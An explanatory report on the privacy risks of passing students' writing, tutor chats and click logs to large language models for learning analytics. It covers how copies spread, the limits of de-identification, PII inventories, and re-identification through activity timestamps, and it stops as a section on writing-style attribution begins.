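# Privacy risks of collecting learner text and interaction data for generative AI analytics

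## How learner text reaches a generative model

Learning analytics is the collection and analysis of data about learners to understand and improve learning. Schools, universities and education companies took it up as courses moved online, and for most of its history the data were clicks and grades. More recently, these organisations have begun passing students' own writing to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read, classify, summarise and write language. This creates privacy risks because students write about themselves and other people in ways that clicks never capture, and because the writing often has to leave the school to reach the model.

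A conventional dashboard draws on page views, quiz scores and assignment submissions. These come from an interaction log, a time-stamped record of what each student did in the learning system. The log might show that a student opened the week 6 reading at 1:40 a.m. and closed it three minutes later, but not why. The reason often appears in learner text, which is anything students write or say that a system keeps as words, including posts, reflections, essays and chats with a tutor or an AI. The student might mention being ill, coming off a late shift or finding the reading badly written. Teachers want to know the reason, but it may also be what the student least wants shared.

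### What the models do with it

Misiejuk, López-Pernas and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Landscape of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Learning Analytics*, searched three databases in July 2024, screened 1,394 papers and kept 41. Seven used a model to code discourse, which means giving each forum post or line of talk a label from a fixed list. Seven built classifiers, mostly for forum and chat messages. Four scored student work, two summarised text and two built dashboards. Only a third of the 41 discussed ethics.

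The review's counts probably understate how much learner text now leaves the institution, because many of the papers it covers used BERT, a 2018 model that sorts text but does not hold a conversation. Researchers can run BERT on an ordinary university computer, whereas the commercial chat models that followed mostly run on the servers of a provider, the outside company that runs the model or the learning tool and receives the data.

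Chat models also made it much easier to classify learner text. Earlier methods needed people to label hundreds or thousands of examples and then train a model on them. In *Automated Classification of Tutors' Dialogue Acts Using Generative AI*, He and Xu (2025) gave GPT-4 snippets of tutoring conversation and told it to pick one of four labels for each (question, hint, correction, confirmation). It agreed with the human label 80% of the time. Their test put no student's privacy at risk, since crowd workers had played both tutor and pupil. GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer ones can be used the same way by anyone who can paste text into a chat window. A single teacher may now be able to decide to send student writing to a company.

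Newer systems use generative models both to talk with students and to analyse those conversations. In *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions*, Ma, Ren and colleagues (2026) present MRDash, a prototype in which one model tutors the student and a second reads the chat afterwards and writes a report for the instructor. The report lists the kinds of question the student asked, briefly summarises the session and flags warning signs such as trying to get direct answers. By default, the instructor sees the report but not the chat. By contrast, *ClassAid* (2026), a system for live programming classes, lets an instructor click on a student's card to open the full history of that student's exchanges with the AI.

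These conversations produce a lot of text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From GenAI Virtual Patient Dialogue Logs to Teacher-Interpretable Process Evidence*, studied 210 medical students who questioned an AI playing a patient with chest pain once a week for five weeks, producing 1,030 dialogues. Based on the weekly averages, a student who completed all five produced about 375 turns. The researchers objected that a final score gives a teacher too little information and a full transcript is too long to read, which is the gap a summarising model fills.

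An LLM's analysis of learner text can affect the student quite directly. In a scholarship programme at Florida State University, 54 computer science students filled in weekly surveys about their grades, courses and personal challenges. *CS-Guide* (Chacko, Haiduc and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to mark each completed survey true or false for categories that include mental health or trauma, social isolation and financial hardship. A second stage turns the marks into recommended actions, from a reminder email to a referral to psychological services.

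### An example course

The example from here on is an invented university course with 400 students that runs for 12 weeks. Each student writes a weekly reflection, for a total of 4,800. Students also post in a discussion forum and have held 2,500 conversations with an AI tutor, a little over six each on average. The learning platform keeps a click log. The teaching team wants an LLM to summarise all of this data.

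At two minutes each, reading the reflections alone would take 160 hours. Removing the names by hand would take about as long.

### The path of one reflection

In week 6 a student writes, "I'm Hanna Brandt, 20418837, and I fell behind because rowing starts at five and I go home to Millbrook every weekend to look after my brother." She submits it to the learning platform, which stores the original under her account with the course and the time.

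Someone on the teaching team then exports the reflections, typically to a spreadsheet. Even a careful export creates a second copy and leaves the first in place. *How Software Engineering Students Use LLMs to Write Research Papers* (2026) describes one such export. The researchers waited until the course had ended and final grades were out. Two teaching assistants then pulled 146 student statements from the submitted assignments, removed identifying information and pasted the statements into a shared spreadsheet before ChatGPT sorted them. They put the statements in random order so that a statement's position would not reveal its writer.

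Next, a program wraps each reflection in a prompt, which combines an instruction with the text it applies to. Prompts are often stored. In Moodle, a widely used learning platform with built-in AI features, the developer documentation, *AI Subsystem*, requires every AI action to store its own data in the platform's database. Its sample code for generating images saves the user's prompt text. A project that works this way has a third copy of the reflection, in a table that the teaching team may not know exists.

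Sending the prompt to the provider's server creates the fourth copy. Moodle's *AI tools* lists OpenAI and Azure AI among the services that can receive requests, along with Ollama, which is software for running a model on one's own machine. In Canvas, another common platform, the teacher presses a "Summarize" button instead of doing an export. The software then sends the model the discussion question and every reply, including any personally identifiable information (PII), which is information that identifies a person, alone or combined with other information, according to GMHEC's *Canvas*, a help page from a consortium of Vermont colleges. New Hampshire's public universities state in USNH's *PSU, UNH Canvas* that the features do not intentionally send PII, but that PII in discussion replies may be sent unintentionally. Hanna typed her own name, so it is sent under either description. How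 long the fourth copy lasts depends on the provider. ManageBac, a school platform, states that the service hosting its models keeps data for about 30 days.

The platform also saves the model's answer, which may keep the substance of what Hanna wrote without her wording. Canvas stores each discussion summary and, according to a reply on the Canvas Community forum, shows the same one until someone adds a new post. If that is right, the summary could still contain the content of a post after a student deletes it.

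Outputs can also be more sensitive than the text they came from, and can be wrong. In early runs of CS-Guide, Chacko and colleagues found that the model sometimes mistook "feeling anxious" in exam week for mental illness and triggered a referral. A student who mentioned nerves before a test would then have a mental health flag in a database.

The output goes from storage to a dashboard. *How do I use IgniteAI Insights for Discussions?*, a guide from Instructure, the company that makes Canvas, describes a screen that shows each student's name next to a relevance rating and evaluation notes on the student's reply. Students cannot see these evaluations, and instructors cannot edit them. People make new copies when they take screenshots or forward the output, even if the dashboard itself creates none. In CS-Guide, one standard action when a student reports trouble with an instructor is to send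 the student's comments to the department's curriculum committee.

The last stage is secondary use, which means using the data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Ma and colleagues loaded their prototype with 230 real AI chat sessions from 22 students in a 2024 programming class, replaced names and student numbers with pseudonyms, and let six instructors and eight students explore it in a workshop. The CS-Guide team hopes to redact its journals and share them with other researchers. Each such use creates another copy, often held by people who never taught the student. If Hanna asks the university to delete her reflection, deleting the platform's entry removes only one of about six copies.

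### What it takes to identify Hanna

Hanna's name and student number are direct identifiers because each identifies one person by itself. The rowing, the home town and the brother are quasi-identifiers, details that identify someone only in combination with others. The US Department of Education's *Personally Identifiable Information for Education Records* uses the term "indirect identifier" and counts both kinds as PII. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a similar legal definition in its *Introduction to anonymisation*, covering people who are identifiable "directly or indirectly".

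"De-identification" is a loose term. *De-Identifying Government Datasets*, from the US standards agency NIST, uses it for any process that removes the association between identifying data and the person. The term describes what someone tried to do to the data, without indicating how well it worked.

The most common form is pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes while keeping each person's records linked. Hanna's sentence becomes "I'm S-217, and I fell behind because rowing starts at five...", and a separate file, the key, records that S-217 is Hanna Brandt. The ICO points out that this is still personal data for whoever holds the key. Li and colleagues similarly replaced their medical students' names with user IDs. The IDs had to stay constant because part of the analysis had to account for the same learner appearing in several weeks.

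Keeping the same code throughout helps the analyst, but it also helps anyone trying to work out who S-217 is. The file holds eleven more reflections under that code, and each may add a detail. Even the one sentence could be enough. Suppose nine of the 400 students row, one of the nine comes from Millbrook, and the rowing club's web page lists its members' home towns. A reader who compares the page with the sentence can identify Hanna without the key. Linking a record back to the person it describes after its identifiers have been removed is called re-identification.

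Learner text can also identify people other than the writer. Chacko and colleagues worried about the instructors whom students discussed in their journals. Masking an instructor's name does little when only one person taught that course that term. They argue that masking the course name doesn't help much either, because an LLM can work out which courses depend on which and identify each course from that pattern. For this reason, they kept the journals off cloud services and ran the model on their own server.

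Anonymisation requires changing the data much more, so that no one can reasonably link it to a person. Hanna's sentence might become "a student fell behind because of sport and family duties", or only part of a count, such as 31 students who mentioned family care that week. Truly anonymised data falls outside UK data protection law, as SCL's *ICO publishes anonymisation guidance* (2025) notes, so it is always tempting to call data anonymised too soon. *How Software Engineering Students Use LLMs to Write Research Papers* describes the 146 statements in the shuffled spreadsheet as anonymised. That may be accurate, but removing names is not enough if what the students wrote could still identify them.

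### Measuring what a name detector misses

Software usually removes the names, and three numbers describe how well it does so. For example, people might find 100 names by hand in a batch of the course's reflections, while a detector flags 90 stretches of text in the same batch, 80 of which are names.

Precision is the share of the detector's findings that are correct: 80 / 90, or 0.89. Recall is the share of the real names that it found: 80 / 100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, on a scale from 0 to 1:

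F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.89 × 0.80) / (0.89 + 0.80) ≈ 0.84

Researchers also use precision and recall to evaluate the analysis itself. When Chacko and colleagues checked the categories that their model had assigned to student journals, precision was 95% and recall was 93%. About one in twenty of the assigned categories was wrong, and the model missed about seven in a hundred of those it should have assigned.

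F1 weights precision and recall equally, but for privacy, missing a name is much worse than flagging a harmless word. On the same 100 names, a detector that flags 80 stretches of text, all of them names, has a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89. Another that flags all 100 names and 25 harmless words has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1.0 and the same F1. The first would send 20 names to the provider and the second would send none, but the F1 scores alone don't show which is which.

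## Listing the personal information in learner text and logs

Before choosing any protection, the teaching team needs an inventory of every kind of personal information, not just names, in the course's reflections, forum posts, tutor chats and click log. The inventory should show where each kind occurs and whom it concerns. Its entries fall into four classes: details that students state, details about other people, details included by accident, and details that nobody wrote down but a model can infer.

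Published checklists are a good place to start, but they are too short. In *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)*, Kizilcec, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) screened 4,654 online maths tutoring transcripts for 15 types of PII before releasing them: names, ages, addresses, other locations, dates, schools, phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, US social security numbers, account numbers, device identifiers, web addresses, IP addresses and any other identifying number. That list covers Hanna's name, student number and home town, but not her rowing, her brother or anything a student might write about health, money or religion.

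### Details students state

The most obvious personal information in learner text is in sentences like "I'm Hanna Brandt, 20418837". Tutoring transcripts give some idea of how common such sentences are. *Redact or Keep?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus that their team at Cornell built from two online maths tutoring platforms for school pupils. Three annotators marked the personally identifiable information (PII) by hand in 1,611 dialogues. Of 403,973 turns, 12,516 (3.1%) contained PII, and 97.1% of those contained a name. Only about 360 turns had PII but no name, so a detector that missed nearly everything except names could still get an excellent overall score.

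The total is slightly inflated because it includes 130 dialogues that the researchers picked because they contained both students' real names and names from maths, such as the Riemann in "Riemann sums". Without those dialogues, the rate is 2.7% of turns.

A rate per turn also understates the problem, because one conversation has many turns. Excluding the hand-picked dialogues, about 60% of conversations contained PII on the platform with short, question-focused sessions, and 96% did on the platform with long scheduled lessons. If the course's 2,500 AI tutor chats resembled the short sessions, about 1,500 would contain PII. The true number is probably lower, since people have less reason to introduce themselves to software than to a human tutor.

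These counts cover only identifiers, so they would leave out a sentence such as "My dad lost his job." Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used a much wider definition, with twenty categories that include health, family life, wealth and state of mind. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and used a language model to classify all 1.24 million user messages. The model flagged 34.5% of them as containing personal information. Job and education made up a quarter of the flagged messages, and mental state, personality and mood made up another 12%. Outright statements of age (1.5%) and gender (0.3%) were rare.

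Multiplying the number of course chats by 34.5% would be a mistake, because the prompt had the model treat whatever a user asked about as concerning that user, unless the message clearly indicated otherwise. A biology student's question about diabetes could therefore count as a health disclosure. The participants also differ from students in a course tool. They were adults recruited and paid through Clickworker, a site for small online jobs, and they shared whole personal accounts, with months of questions about work, relationships and religion. Someone using a university's tutor for week 6 homework has less occasion to bring these up, and may suspect that a lecturer can read the chat. The participants were more like students in being mostly young and comfortable with technology, and 37% of the 1,057 people in the main sample were 18 to 24.

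Reflections could well be more revealing than tutor chats, because the assignment asks for personal experience. Measured rates of disclosure are hard to find. *Feasibility of Privacy-preserving Locally Hosted Language Models* (Rejeleene, Byram and colleagues, 2026) scored medical students' reflective essays on a laptop, partly because medical schools worry about sending such narratives to outside companies. The study used only ten essays and did not count what they disclosed. The categories that Chacko and colleagues used to mark students' weekly journals are more useful here, as a second checklist alongside the PII types. They include illness lasting several weeks, bereavement, relationship trouble, homesickness and a job that interferes with study.

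The wording of the assignment affects how much personal information the team collects. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students tended to disclose sensitive information when they thought the chatbot needed it for a good answer. Some chose not to anonymise if there was even a slight chance of a worse answer. If the weekly prompt is "What held you back this week?", a student who was ill may mention the illness to answer it well. Asking "Which idea in the reading was hardest?" would collect less personal information.

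Learners make some of the most serious disclosures without being asked. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, cite child-protection research showing that children often reveal abuse indirectly, a piece at a time, while talking about something else. They examined 17 sets of safety categories for AI systems and found no category for a child reporting harm by another person. They then sent five invented messages to six consumer chatbots, including one in which a child mentions violence at home while asking for homework help. None of the 30 replies asked the kind of open follow-up question that child interviewers are trained to ask. The test did not measure how often such messages occur, and most university students are adults, but the course team should still look for signs of distress in the tutor chats as well as the reflections.

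The inventory should mark these entries separately and name someone who will respond to them. Otherwise an analyst could read that learner S-217 feels unsafe at home and have no way to find out who S-217 is.

### Details about other people

Students write about other people, including some who are not enrolled in the course. A reflection might mention a father's redundancy or a flatmate's eating disorder. A forum post might complain that "Tom in group 4 has been drunk at every meeting". If some students are on hospital placements, their reflections will also describe patients, as in "A retired postman on my ward refused dialysis again." In a small town, readers might recognise that patient without a name.

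In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, second-year medical students wrote about a clinical experience and discussed it with a trained facilitator, who had to make sure the text contained no patient-identifiable information before signing it off. The researchers collected reflections only after the facilitator had signed them off. A program that exports reflections as soon as students submit them would bypass any such check.

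Students may not see these details as a problem. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, some students treated information differently depending on whose it was. Students also saw less risk in sharing only part of someone's sensitive information, but partial details can still be quasi-identifiers.

Staff also enter students' personal information into chatbots. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, including one in which an associate professor wanted help with a recommendation letter. The message included when the professor had met the student, the courses the student had taken and a mark of 76. An inventory that covers only what students type would miss these details.

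Conversations can also include personal information from people who have not agreed to share it. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) describes research on private messages donated by young people, where every archive also contained messages from friends who had not directly joined the study. The course forum has the same problem. Suppose 300 of the 400 students agree to let researchers use their posts. The team can drop the other 100 students' posts, but the remaining posts will still quote those students, answer them by name and sometimes repeat what they said about themselves.

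### Details carried in by accident

The clearest evidence of accidental disclosure comes from *The StudyChat Dataset* (McNichols, Ikram and Lan, 2026). The researchers built a web application that worked like ChatGPT and offered it to students in a programming-heavy artificial intelligence course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Over two semesters, 203 of the 295 students agreed to take part, and they sent 16,851 messages. The researchers checked 12 random conversations from each course topic for personal information. Most of what they found was in terminal output and error messages that students had pasted in.

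Learners can reveal their names when they paste error messages, because computers put usernames in file paths. If Hanna's statistics software fails to open a file, the error message may include "/Users/hannabrandt/week6.csv". When she pastes the message into the tutor to find out what went wrong, she also shares her name. The StudyChat messages exposed GitHub account names in the same way. About 18% of all student messages consisted of background material such as error messages, code or assignment instructions, so students had many opportunities to share identifying details by accident.

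McNichols and colleagues wrote a script to remove the patterns they had seen and anything that matched the course roster. It removed 6,413 possible exposures. That count also covers assignments students submitted, and a single error message can repeat a username several times, so it can't be converted to a rate per message.

They then read another 12 conversations per topic and found nothing more, though they acknowledge that this is no guarantee. By a standard rule of thumb, when a random sample of *n* items contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. If the topics were the course's seven assignments, the second sample had 84 conversations, and 3/84 is about 3.6%. Nearly 80 of the dataset's 2,214 conversations could therefore still contain something the script missed.

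Some tools send text that the student didn't paste. The AI tutor in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), which cybersecurity students used during practical exercises, automatically attached the student's open terminal and file to every question, even one as short as "why doesn't this work?" The team has to inspect the full request that each tool sends, because the chat window may show only part of it.

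Personal information also appears outside programming work. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a commercial detector for personally identifiable information (PII) on the ChatGPT conversations and found PII in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. The translation figure may reflect people pasting in whole letters or emails. A student who wants help with the English in a letter to a landlord may not remove the address.

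Speech recordings pick up still more personal information, because a microphone records whoever is in the room. *Best Practices and Considerations for Child Speech Corpus Collection and Curation* (2025) warns that children's recordings can contain the names of children, adults and schools, and parts of addresses, and advises researchers to discard those parts of the audio. Separating the speakers helps only a little. The program in *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026) separates the teacher's speech from the pupils', but the paper's ethics statement cautions that the teacher remains identifiable and that sorting errors can leave pupils' speech in. If the course adds seminar transcripts, they need a separate entry in the inventory.

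### Details a model can infer

Students can reveal personal information without stating it. The best test of this on student writing is *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025). The study gave GPT-4o 5,592 argumentative essays on six topics, drawn from a public collection of writing by US students in grades 6 to 12 (roughly ages 11 to 18). In separate sessions, the model guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, and scored the essay. It could answer "uncertain" for either guess. The researchers ran each task five times with differently worded prompts and took the majority answer for the guesses.

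GPT-4o answered "uncertain" about the writer's gender for 92% of essays on average. For the rest, its accuracy was between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the topic. It answered "uncertain" about the writer's first language for at most 3% of essays, and its accuracy on first language was between 0.75 and 0.87.

Nearly all the writers were native speakers, so a program that always answered "native" would have beaten GPT-4o's language result on five of the six topics.

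| Essay topic | Accuracy of always answering "native" | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Summer projects | 97.0% | 86.8% |
| Mandatory extracurricular activities | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Cell phones at school | 96.1% | 79.4% |
| Grades for extracurricular activities | 95.4% | 75.3% |
| Community service | 95.8% | 84.1% |
| Distance learning | 75.0% | 86.2% |

The model clearly did better than this simple rule only on the distance learning essays, where a quarter of the writers were non-native speakers. In the summer projects essays, just 26 of the 875 writers were non-native. Even if GPT-4o found all 26, its accuracy implies that it also labelled more than 100 native speakers as non-native, so at least four out of five "non-native" labels on that topic were wrong. A university that stored these guesses would hold false information about many of its students.

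Yang and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's guesses with its errors in scoring the essays on a scale of 1 to 6. When the model had correctly identified a writer's first language, its average scoring error was about 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. When it had not, the error was 0.04 points larger for native speakers. They found little bias by gender. Because the model guessed and scored in separate sessions, the guess can't have caused the scoring error. One possible explanation is that the essays with the strongest second-language features are the easiest to recognise and the hardest for the model to score accurately.

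The risk is more direct when one stage of a system passes its guess about a student to the next. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models for feedback on 600 eighth-grade essays from the same collection, sometimes adding a sentence such as "The student has a learning disability designation." When the prompt described a student by race, language status or disability, the same essay often got more praise and less substantive criticism. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the prompt included only a name that suggested race or gender. This suggests that an explicit label from an earlier stage could do more harm than the student's name would.

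A model's guesses about a user can also remain on record after the task ends. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of how language models guess users' demographics, warns that other systems may log a guess, combine it with other guesses and act on it, leaving the user with a profile they cannot inspect or correct. The inventory should therefore cover the models' outputs as well as their inputs.

#### Health and mood

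Health may be the trait that students least want a model to infer. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had one model play each person in a chat with a second model about how that person was feeling. The role-playing model was instructed to treat personal information as private. A separate model then read each chat and tried to infer 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and severity of depression. It recovered 33–41% of each profile, and when it made a guess, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the chats exposed at least one sensitive mental health attribute. Exposure was not concentrated in the longer chats or among the most distressed people.

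These conversations were synthetic and all about mental health, so the rates don't apply to homework help. They are more relevant to a weekly reflection that asks students how they are coping.

Even the click log may contain some of this information. VarastehNezhad and Taghiyareh (2026), in *Behavioral and Performance Indicators of Depression and Anxiety in Electronic Learning Systems*, compared the Moodle logs of 97 computer engineering students in Iran with their scores on standard depression and anxiety questionnaires. Students with higher depression scores tended to be active at different times, have longer sessions and submit homework closer to the deadline. More weekend activity was associated with higher anxiety. The study looked for associations across students and did not test whether the logs could identify an individual student as depressed. A late shift or a new baby could also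 produce similar patterns. But twelve weeks of time-stamped activity would still give a model some basis for guessing about a student's mental health, even if the file contained no learner text.

#### Why deleting names doesn't stop inference

Software can cut out a name because it appears in one place, but clues to traits such as first language and age are usually spread through the whole text. Missing articles, unusual prepositions and word order may reveal a writer's first language. Slang, worries and assumptions about what everyone knows may reveal their age. Removing all these clues would mean rewriting the text.

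Removing Hanna's name, student number and home town from her reflection still leaves her mentions of early rowing and weekends at home with her brother. From these, a model can infer that the writer is an athlete with caring duties whose family lives within travelling distance. It might also use the caring duties to predict that the writer is a woman. That prediction would be correct for Hanna, but it relies on a stereotype and would be wrong for a man who wrote the same sentence.

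Zaman and Garimella tested this on the donated ChatGPT histories. They first used a model to remove messages in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then guessed three traits from the rest of each history. The table compares its F1, averaged across groups and weighted by their size, with the F1 from always guessing the most common group.

| Trait | Model's F1 | F1 from always guessing the most common group |
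|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The country result is weaker evidence than it looks because place names may have stayed in the text. The paper's introduction says names and places were removed, but its methods section describes using the software that finds them only to count disclosures. Many Brazilians also revealed their country by writing in Portuguese. Gender is a better test, and the model often settled on the right answer after reading only the first 5% of a history.

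The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, often because it treated questions about software or finance as signs that the user was a man. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Even after names are deleted, a model can therefore still correctly guess the traits of students who fit the stereotypes, and it can mislabel the others.

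### Filling in the inventory

The team can start by listing every column in each export and every field that each tool sends automatically, including IP addresses, file names and attached context. This takes an afternoon and doesn't require reading any student's writing.

The next step is to read a random sample from each source. Reading 300 of the reflections would take about ten hours. If none of the 300 mentions a patient, the rule of thumb above gives an upper limit of about 1% for the share that do, or 48 reflections in the full set. Rare but serious kinds of information therefore belong in the inventory even when the sample contains none. The reader should be someone who already has access, such as the course's lecturer, because showing the text to anyone new is itself a disclosure. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* avoided this disclosure by using software to de-identify the donated messages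 without anyone reading them, although that makes unexpected kinds of information harder to spot.

Published results are a safer way than an experiment to find out which personal details a model can infer about students. Asking a model to guess the traits of the course's own students would create the records that the team is trying to avoid.

Each entry should then state whether the weekly summary needs the detail, because the team may be able to leave it out of the export if not. The entry should also state whether the detail would remain after software deleted names and student numbers, in which case the team needs some other protection. The table shows part of a completed inventory for the course, with invented examples.

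| Class | Example | Where it occurs | Whom it concerns | Needed for the summary? | Remains after deleting names and student numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | "I'm Hanna Brandt, 20418837" | Reflections, tutor chats | The writer | No | No, if the software finds both |
| Stated | "I've been off my medication since September" | Reflections | The writer | Only as part of a count | Yes |
| Stated | "I can't buy the textbook until my loan arrives" | Reflections, forum | The writer | Only as part of a count | Yes |
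| Stated, may need a response | "I don't feel safe at home right now" | Tutor chats | The writer | No; a named member of staff follows it up | Yes |
| Other people | "My dad lost his job in March" | Reflections | The writer's father | No | Yes |
| Other people | "Tom in group 4 has been drunk at every meeting" | Forum | A classmate | No | Partly; "group 4" stays |
| Other people | "A retired postman on my ward refused dialysis again" | Placement reflections | A patient | No | Yes |
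| By accident | "/Users/hannabrandt/week6.csv" in an error message | Tutor chats | The writer | No | Possibly; software may not recognise the username as a name |
| By accident | An IP address belonging to a hospital | Click log | The student | No | Yes |
| Inferred | First language, from grammar and word choice | All text | The writer | No | Yes |
| Inferred | Caring duties, from weekends at home | Reflections | The writer and a relative | Only as part of a count | Yes |
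| Inferred | Low mood, from long sessions and late submissions | Click log | The student | No | Yes |

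## Testing whether students can be identified once names are gone

Without Hanna's name, student number and home town, her reflection still mentions early rowing and weekends at home with her brother. A stranger would learn little from this, but another member of the rowing club might know at once who wrote it. A test of whether readers can still identify students therefore has to start by establishing who the readers are and what they already know.

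### Who might identify a student

Classmates know who rows, who missed Tuesday's seminar and who leaves early every Friday. They also have samples of each other's writing from the course forum, where students post under their own names. They aren't supposed to see the reflections, but a lecturer might quote one on a slide or leave the dashboard open on a projector.

A teacher may know less about students' lives but has their marks, attendance and extension requests. The teacher can also open the learning platform, which still holds the original reflections under students' names. Searching there for "rowing starts at five" would identify Hanna. Removing names from the export gives almost no protection against staff who can read the originals, so the team has to rely on rules about what staff may look up.

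An outside researcher who receives the file for secondary use probably knows none of the students, but has the complete dataset and plenty of time. The researcher could look for matching details in students' social media posts or in what the school publishes. *De-identification is Insufficient to Protect Student Privacy* (2021) showed that linking de-identified school data to public school data could reveal sensitive information about pupils. Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2025) point out in *Too Detailed to Share* that the matching details don't have to be public. Someone may have seen the student working. A researcher could also learn some of what a classmate knows from a cousin who takes the course.

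A stranger has only the text, perhaps because someone leaked or published it, and web search. Until recently, strangers posed little threat to most people because reading thousands of pages and checking each clue took too long. LLMs that can search the web have made this much faster.

Some readers identify a student without trying. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) counts this "spontaneous recognition" as a form of attack, alongside deliberate attempts and attacks that follow a data breach. A tutor who thinks "that must be Hanna" while checking the model's summaries has re-identified her. A contract that forbids attempts to identify students does not prevent this kind of recognition.

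### Identifying students from click times

The course's click log contains no student writing, but each student's activity times form a pattern that few others share. Unicity measures how distinctive these patterns are. It is the share of people in a dataset who can be singled out from a given number of known events.

To calculate it, a program picks a few of one student's events at random and counts how many students in the dataset have all of them. If only one does, the events have singled out that student. The program repeats this for every student and reports the share who were singled out. The table shows a week of activity for four students.

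| Student | Times active |
|---|---|
| S-101 | Mon 09:00, Tue 20:15, Thu 22:40 |
| S-102 | Mon 09:00, Tue 20:15, Fri 07:30 |
| S-103 | Mon 09:00, Wed 13:05, Thu 22:40 |
| S-217 | Mon 09:00, Wed 13:05, Sun 21:50 |

Suppose an attacker knows one time at which Hanna was active. Monday at 09:00 is useless because all four students were active then, and Wednesday at 13:05 leaves two candidates. Only Sunday at 21:50 points to S-217 alone, so one randomly chosen time singles her out with a probability of 1/3. The same is true of S-102, because of Friday morning. No single time singles out S-101 or S-103. The unicity for one known time is the average over the four students:

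(0 + 1/3 + 0 + 1/3) / 4 = 1/6, or about 17%

If the attacker knows two times, there are three possible pairs for each student. Either pair that includes Sunday singles out S-217, and either pair that includes Friday singles out S-102. For S-101, only Tuesday and Thursday together work, and for S-103, only Wednesday and Thursday. Unicity rises to 50%:

(1/3 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 2/3) / 4 = 1/2

Three known activity times are enough to single out every student. S-101 was never active at an unusual time, but no other student was active at all three of the same times.

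#### Results from real logs

Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *The Third-Party Access Effect*, calculated unicity for four sets of educational logs. One set came from a Japanese secondary school where 752 pupils used an e-book system called BookRoll for a semester, mostly in mathematics and English. The researchers rounded the times to the minute, since an attacker is unlikely to know to the second when a pupil turned a page. Four of these rounded timestamps singled out 91.3% of the pupils on average. Each pupil had about 8,600 log entries, so an attacker would need to know only a tiny fraction of a pupil's activity.

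Unicity was lower in larger datasets. In two weeks of vocabulary lessons by 115,222 users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, it levelled off below 60% as the number of known times increased. In 15 months of logs from 297,915 people preparing for an English exam, it levelled off below 30%. This is probably because, with more users, someone else is more often active in the same minutes.

How easily students can be singled out depends on more than their number. Ito and colleagues also studied 51 students in a single university module. When the attacker knew only a few times, these students were harder to single out than the 752 pupils, despite being a much smaller group. The researchers suggest this is because the 51 attended the same lectures and opened the materials together, whereas the pupils came from several classes. When the attacker knew more times, unicity was high for the module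 too. The invented course has a shared timetable like the module, but about eight times as many students, so the team can't take the course's unicity from either dataset.

These averages also hide large differences between students. A student who opens the reading only during lectures always appears in the log alongside many others, but if Hanna opens it at 04:30 before rowing, she may be the only person in the log at that minute every week.

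The calculation also picks known times at random, while a real attacker has to use whatever times they can observe. Someone sitting next to Hanna in a lecture can see when she is active, but much of the course is active at the same time. A social media post at 01:43 saying "finally finished the week 6 reading" is far more useful, because fewer students are probably active then. The true risk could therefore be higher or lower than the unicity figure.

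#### Rounding the times

The simplest protection is to make the times less exact, for example by replacing "Sunday 21:50" with "Sunday". Ito and colleagues found that rounding to dates brought unicity close to zero in three of their four datasets, even when the attacker knew eight dates on which a student was active. In the university module, a few dates still singled out several students, because students there didn't open the materials every day and the dates on which they did were distinctive.

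The toy table has the same problem because each time in it falls on a different day, so rounding to dates leaves unicity unchanged. In the 400-student course, rounding might protect students who log in most days but not those who log in only occasionally. It would also remove the time of day, so the team could no longer study late-night work.

Replacing the log with totals may not prevent identification either. Ito and colleagues cite an earlier study of a learning platform in which 24% of learners had a unique number of log entries.

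#### Being unique is not the same as being identified

Unicity can overstate the risk, as Ito and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher may see that S-217 was the only student active at 21:50 on Sunday without knowing who S-217 is. To identify her, the researcher needs a fairly accurate time linked to a name, and needs to know that the named person is in the dataset. d'Entremont and colleagues note that European data protection guidelines similarly distinguish isolating a record from identifying the person.

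If someone makes the connection, however, they get everything filed under the same code, and the university probably never finds out. In the invented course, a few known click times could lead to all twelve of Hanna's reflections. The team can make this harder by using different codes for the log and the text. It also has to remove or round the submission times in the text export. Otherwise, a reflection submitted at 23:52 would match the log entry for that time, and the two codes could be linked again.

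### Identifying students from their writing style

Authorship attribution means working out who wrote a text by comparing it with other writing by candidate authors. Older methods measure features such as punctuation, sentence length and how often common words like "the" and "but" appear. Newer ones use a neural network trained to give similar scores to texts by the same person. Both rank the candidates from most to least likely.

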